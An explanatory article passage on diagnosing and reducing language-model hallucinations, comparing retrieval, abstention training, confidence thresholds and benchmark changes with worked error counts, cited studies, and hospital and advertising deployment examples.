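In the earlier example, the model cannot produce the answers to 400 of 1,000 questions. It guesses on 90% of those and makes 372 errors in all. Suppose retrieval supplies 60% of the missing facts and the model uses them correctly. That leaves 160 questions it cannot answer. It guesses on 144 of them and gets 5% right, so about 137 guesses are wrong. Adding the 30 errors with other causes gives about 167.

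Now suppose the developer leaves out retrieval and trains the model to guess on 30% of the 400 questions instead of 90%. The model then makes 120 guesses and gets 114 wrong, which brings its total to 144 errors.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model as it is | 588 | 372 | 40 | |
| With retrieval | 817 | 167 | 16 | 55% |
| With training | 576 | 144 | 280 | 61% |
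| With both | 812 | 76 | 112 | 80% |

Missing facts and guessing have the same attributable fraction, 92%. Their preventable shares differ only because one remedy works slightly better than the other.

Each remedy prevents fewer errors when it is applied second. Retrieval prevents 205 errors in the original model but only 68 in a model already trained to guess less. Training prevents 228 errors by itself and 91 after retrieval. A team that added the two separate results would expect to prevent 433 errors, which is more than the model makes. Multiplying the fractions of errors that each remedy leaves gives a better estimate. Of the 342 errors that occur only when both causes are present, retrieval leaves 40% and training leaves a third, so together they leave about 13%, or 46 errors. This works only if the remedies act independently, which the team has to test.

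The two remedies prevent similar numbers of errors, but retrieval adds 229 right answers while training loses 12. To compare them, let a right answer be worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. Retrieval then scores 817 − 167*L* and training scores 576 − 144*L*. Training is the better first step only if *L* is above about 10.5, meaning that a wrong answer does more than ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

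The example also favors training by assuming that it doesn't make the model abstain on any of the other 600 questions. If the model abstained on 10% of them, it would lose another 57 right answers and prevent only three more errors. Such losses are common. *KARL* (2026) reports that several existing methods of abstention training significantly reduced accuracy, while its own method largely avoided this.

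In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) checked a model's replies against web pages during training and rewarded only replies that didn't contradict the pages. In an 8-billion-parameter model, wrong short answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, a preventable share of 54%. When asked for its best guess, the model was about as accurate as before, so the training had mainly changed its answering policy.

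### Do the gains add up in practice?

A few recent studies have tested remedies separately and together. Wei and colleagues' experiment with abstention training and retrieved documents included a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose averages show that a count of errors can be misleading.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| Retrieved documents | 38.6% | 46.5% |
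| Abstention training | 18.6% | 12.9% |
| Both | 37.6% | 14.6% |

The retrieved documents alone prevented 15 errors per hundred questions. After abstention training, they added almost 2 errors per hundred but doubled the number of right answers. A team that counted only errors would stop after the training, and its users would get 19 fewer right answers per hundred. Wei and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the documents reduced errors only after abstention training, so a team that tested retrieval alone might have rejected part of the best combination.

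*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) combined two ways of making a model abstain. One was an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The other was a gate, a program that blocked an answer if the model's repeated answers disagreed, changed when the question was reworded, or shared few words with the supplied documents. On 50 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo made 25 errors with neither, 3 with the instruction alone, 12 with the gate alone and 2 with both. Adding the gate therefore prevented 13 errors when there was no instruction, but only one when there was.

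In two newer models, the instruction alone prevented every error, so adding the gate could not reduce errors further. The gate alone failed on most questions with conflicting sources, because the models kept repeating the same source's answer and so looked consistent. The test is very small and the models are old, but causal pies predict this overlap when two remedies remove the same slice.

Too much of a remedy can also undo some of its benefit. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. Some questions were about features newer than the searchable documents, so the models should have abstained. One round of retrieval raised correct abstentions on those questions from 17.1% to 56.4%, and accuracy on the answerable questions from 24.3% to 68.5%. Letting the models request up to two more rounds lowered correct abstentions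 to 46.4% and raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. One model first abstained on a question about an unfamiliar creature, the Sulfur Cube, but after searching further it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

The extra rounds also came with a different prompt, so the additional documents may not be the only cause. The first round is not guaranteed to help either, since Joren and colleagues found that insufficient documents made a Gemma model guess far more often. A developer has to measure the effect on the actual system.

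### A procedure for choosing

A team can put these ideas into practice in five steps.

1. **Sample errors from real use.** With 300 errors, an estimated share near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The team should also sample abstentions, to find questions that the model could have answered.
2. **Sort the errors with the tests for each cause.** The team makes the four changes from the factorial test, one at a time. An error can go into several groups.
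3. **Estimate each preventable share.** This is the share of errors that involve the cause, multiplied by the share of those that the remedy is likely to stop. For retrieval in the example, it is 92% × 60% = 55%.
4. **Try the remedies singly and in pairs on new questions.** Four remedies require 11 trials: one with no remedy, four with one and six with two.
5. **Recheck for new errors.** The team compares the answers to each question before and after the change, then sorts a fresh sample, because the remaining errors will have a different mix of causes.

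For the second step, *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) provides error categories for assistants that use retrieval, with remedies for each. In one example, a user asks how much a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved documents cover 2018 but do not mention fundraising, and the assistant answers that the company raised nothing. The assistant should have abstained because the collection does not contain the answer, though a team might mistake this for a search failure.

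The fourth step, like the factorial test, requires separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Even with these counts, systems that answer different shares of the questions are hard to compare. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers per question asked, and the second gives far more right ones. These figures don't show which model better judges when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate if it gave only its most confident answers. Testers should therefore compare the error rates of two systems when both answer the same share of questions.

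Zhang and colleagues also provide a way to do the accounting in the fifth step:

errors after = errors before − (errors corrected − right answers broken) − wrong answers withheld

A remedy that corrects 50 errors and breaks 40 right answers has the same net gain as one that corrects 10 and breaks none, but the 40 broken answers may share a cause that is easy to fix. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes such a case. A model was about six points less accurate when told to answer only from retrieved documents than when it answered from memory. It correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team from memory, but when given documents it replied that it did not have enough information, because the search had missed the relevant passage. Allowing the model to use its memory when the search fails might restore those answers, though it could also bring back some guesses.

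### The same diagnosis, two deployments

Suppose a hospital and an advertising agency both use the model in the 1,000-question example, the hospital as a medical reference tool for its staff and the agency as a brainstorming assistant. The model's errors have the same causes in both places. If the hospital sets *L* at 20 and the agency sets it at 0.5, the remedies score as follows.

| | Medical reference (*L* = 20) | Brainstorming (*L* = 0.5) |
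|---|---|---|
| The model as it is | −6,852 | 402 |
| With retrieval | −2,523 | 734 |
| With less guessing | −2,304 | 504 |
| With both | −708 | 774 |

The hospital should reduce guessing first and then add retrieval. The agency should start with retrieval, which provides most of the possible gain. Reducing guessing afterwards adds just 40 points, so the agency should do it only if it takes little work. If false answers did almost no harm to the agency, with *L* below about 0.05, a stricter policy would make its assistant worse.

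The hospital should also not release the tool yet, because its score is negative even with both remedies, while a tool that always abstained would score zero. If the hospital could end guessing completely after adding retrieval, the tool would give 810 right answers and 30 wrong ones, for a score of 210. Those 30 errors have other causes, such as misread questions. They were 8% of the errors at the start and are about 40% once both imperfect remedies are in place, so the hospital should investigate them next.

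Brainstorming also differs from the example in that many of its prompts have no single right answer, and a suggestion that fails may still lead to a good idea. Artificial Analysis similarly says that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might not work can be useful elsewhere, such as in coding new features. The agency could let the assistant suggest slogans freely and apply a stricter policy only when the assistant states facts about a client or a competitor.

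One model can serve both customers if the decision to abstain is adjustable. Zhang and colleagues trained models only for accuracy, then used a separate program to estimate the confidence of each answer and withhold those below a chosen threshold. When all the systems answered the same share of questions, this approach's error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than that of Wei and colleagues' method, and 8 to 9 points lower than those of two others. The 1.5-point advantage is small and did not appear in every comparison. But the hospital and the agency could each set their own threshold, whereas retraining a model with different rewards under Wei's method barely changed how often it answered.

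### Who can act on each cause

Even the best remedy is of little use to someone who cannot apply it. A hospital that uses a commercial model can correct its own documents, which the laboratory that trained the model cannot do, but it cannot change how the model was trained. In the table, a deployer is an organisation that builds a model into a product or service.

| Cause | Laboratory | Benchmark maker | Deployer | User |
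|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Add training data | Test rare facts | Add retrieval | Supply a source |
| Weak recall | Train the model to recall better | Test storage and recall separately | Turn thinking on | Ask about one fact at a time |
| Guessing | Reward abstention | Penalise wrong answers | Choose a cautious model or add a check | Ask for "I don't know" when unsure |
| Missing or false input | Train on defective inputs | Include missing files in tests | Check files and documents | Confirm that the upload worked |

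The laboratory has the most options for reducing guessing, and only it can correct the reward model used in training. Many laboratories use reward models, which are programs that score replies by predicting what people will prefer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all the reward models it tested preferred direct wrong answers to wrong answers that expressed uncertainty. They were also much worse at recognising right answers that expressed some doubt. Correcting the scoring reduced both problems. A laboratory could therefore check its reward model before spending money on new abstention training that the reward model might undo.

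Changing the prompt is the easiest fix for deployers, but it does not always work. Mohamadi and colleagues found that leading models ignored stated penalties for errors. If this happens, a deployer can switch to a more cautious model or check answers with separate software.

Users are the least reliable check on hallucinations. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people questions designed to make the AI's advice wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors helped, but did not restore their caution.

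Experience makes users a little better at resisting an unreliable assistant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the least reliable of three assistants persuaded 56% of the people who disagreed with it in the first round and 35% in the fourth, as they learned how often it was wrong. In a final round, it still persuaded them 61% of the time. Deployers should measure how many errors users catch before counting user checks as a remedy.

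### Fix one product or change the benchmarks?

Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, contrasted two strategies of prevention. The high-risk strategy protects the people who are most likely to fall ill. The population strategy is meant to reduce the causes of incidence, the rate of new cases in the whole population. John, in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, gives a minimum price for alcohol as an example of the population strategy. Such a policy may do little for any one person but still improve public health, because it reaches so many people.

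Adding retrieval and a strict answering policy to a hospital's tool is a high-risk strategy. Changing the benchmarks that all laboratories compete on is a population strategy. To compare them using invented numbers, suppose that AI products answer 100 million questions a month and get 10% wrong. Medical and legal products answer one million of those questions, with the same error rate.

- Fixes to the medical and legal products prevent 80% of their 100,000 errors, or 80,000 errors a month.
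- New benchmarks prevent only 5% of errors, but they do so in every product, which comes to 500,000 errors a month.

The benchmarks prevent six times as many errors as the product fixes. But if an error in a medical or legal product does 20 times as much harm as one elsewhere, the product fixes prevent more than twice as much harm. The two strategies prevent equal harm when such an error is 6.6 times as harmful.

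Product fixes work as soon as the deployer installs them, but the deployer may have to repeat them whenever it changes models. Changing the benchmarks could also benefit later models, but only if it changes how laboratories train, and the evidence that it would is weak.

Rose also explained why the link is hard to study. If everyone in a population is exposed to a cause, comparing the sick with the healthy will show only who is more susceptible, not the cause itself. Similarly, if nearly every laboratory scores its models' answers as simply right or wrong, comparing the models may show which are more prone to guessing but not how the scoring affects them all.

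According to Rose, the two strategies do not usually compete, but finding and controlling the causes of incidence should come first. For hallucination, different people would carry out the two strategies, so neither has to wait. A hospital should fix its own tool, since it has no influence over the leaderboards, and a benchmark maker can change its scoring this year.

### Do users and computing costs rule out abstention?

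In September 2025 the website Singularity Hub published an objection to abstention as a remedy, arguing that it could drive away users and raise computing costs. If people prefer an assistant that always answers, a company that trains its model to abstain may lose them to a competitor.

There is good evidence that people dislike refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people in the United States each rated an assistant's replies to 18 questions. They were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. News readers seem to make a similar tradeoff. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports that people keep asking chatbots about the news even though they know the answers are imperfect.

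People dislike refusals, but Nahar and colleagues found no significant difference in overall ratings of assistants that never refused, refused twice or refused four times. When refusals were rare, explaining them, for example by saying that the assistant had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the assistant refused four questions out of 18, the explanation made no significant difference.

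The experiment also left out the main benefit of abstention, which is that the remaining answers become more reliable. In every group, half of the definite answers were false, so refusals replaced as many true answers as false ones. Participants rated the answers but did not have to act on them. A doctor who has once relied on a wrong dose might rate a refusal differently. To find out, researchers could let people use two assistants for several weeks, one of which abstains mainly when it would have been wrong, and see which one they keep using.

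Retrieval can make a strict policy easier to accept. In the 1,000-question example, the model abstains on 28% of questions after training alone, but on 11% with retrieval added. Explanations helped at that lower rate, which is two refusals in 18.

An assistant can also give a doubtful answer with a warning. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added expressions of doubt only where the AI was wrong, and people's acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%. When the AI itself chose where to express doubt, it also did so on some correct statements, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. Like abstention, warnings therefore depend on how well the assistant can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

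The cost objection applies mainly to methods that ask the model the same question repeatedly. If an answer costs one cent and a consistency check triples that, checking 100 answers adds $2. For GPT-5 on SimpleQA, such a check prevented about 30 wrong answers per hundred, or about 7 cents per error prevented at that price. A hospital would pay that, but a company with a free chatbot might not. Easier questions produce fewer errors, so preventing each one costs more.

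Some methods don't need repeated answers. A model that has learned to abstain does so without extra computation. Zhang and colleagues got their best results from a small probe that estimates confidence from the model's internal activity, which takes far less computation than generating several answers. A hospital that rents a commercial model cannot build such a probe because it lacks access to the model's internals. The hospital can still limit the extra computation by running the consistency check only on questions where an error would be dangerous, such as those about drug doses.
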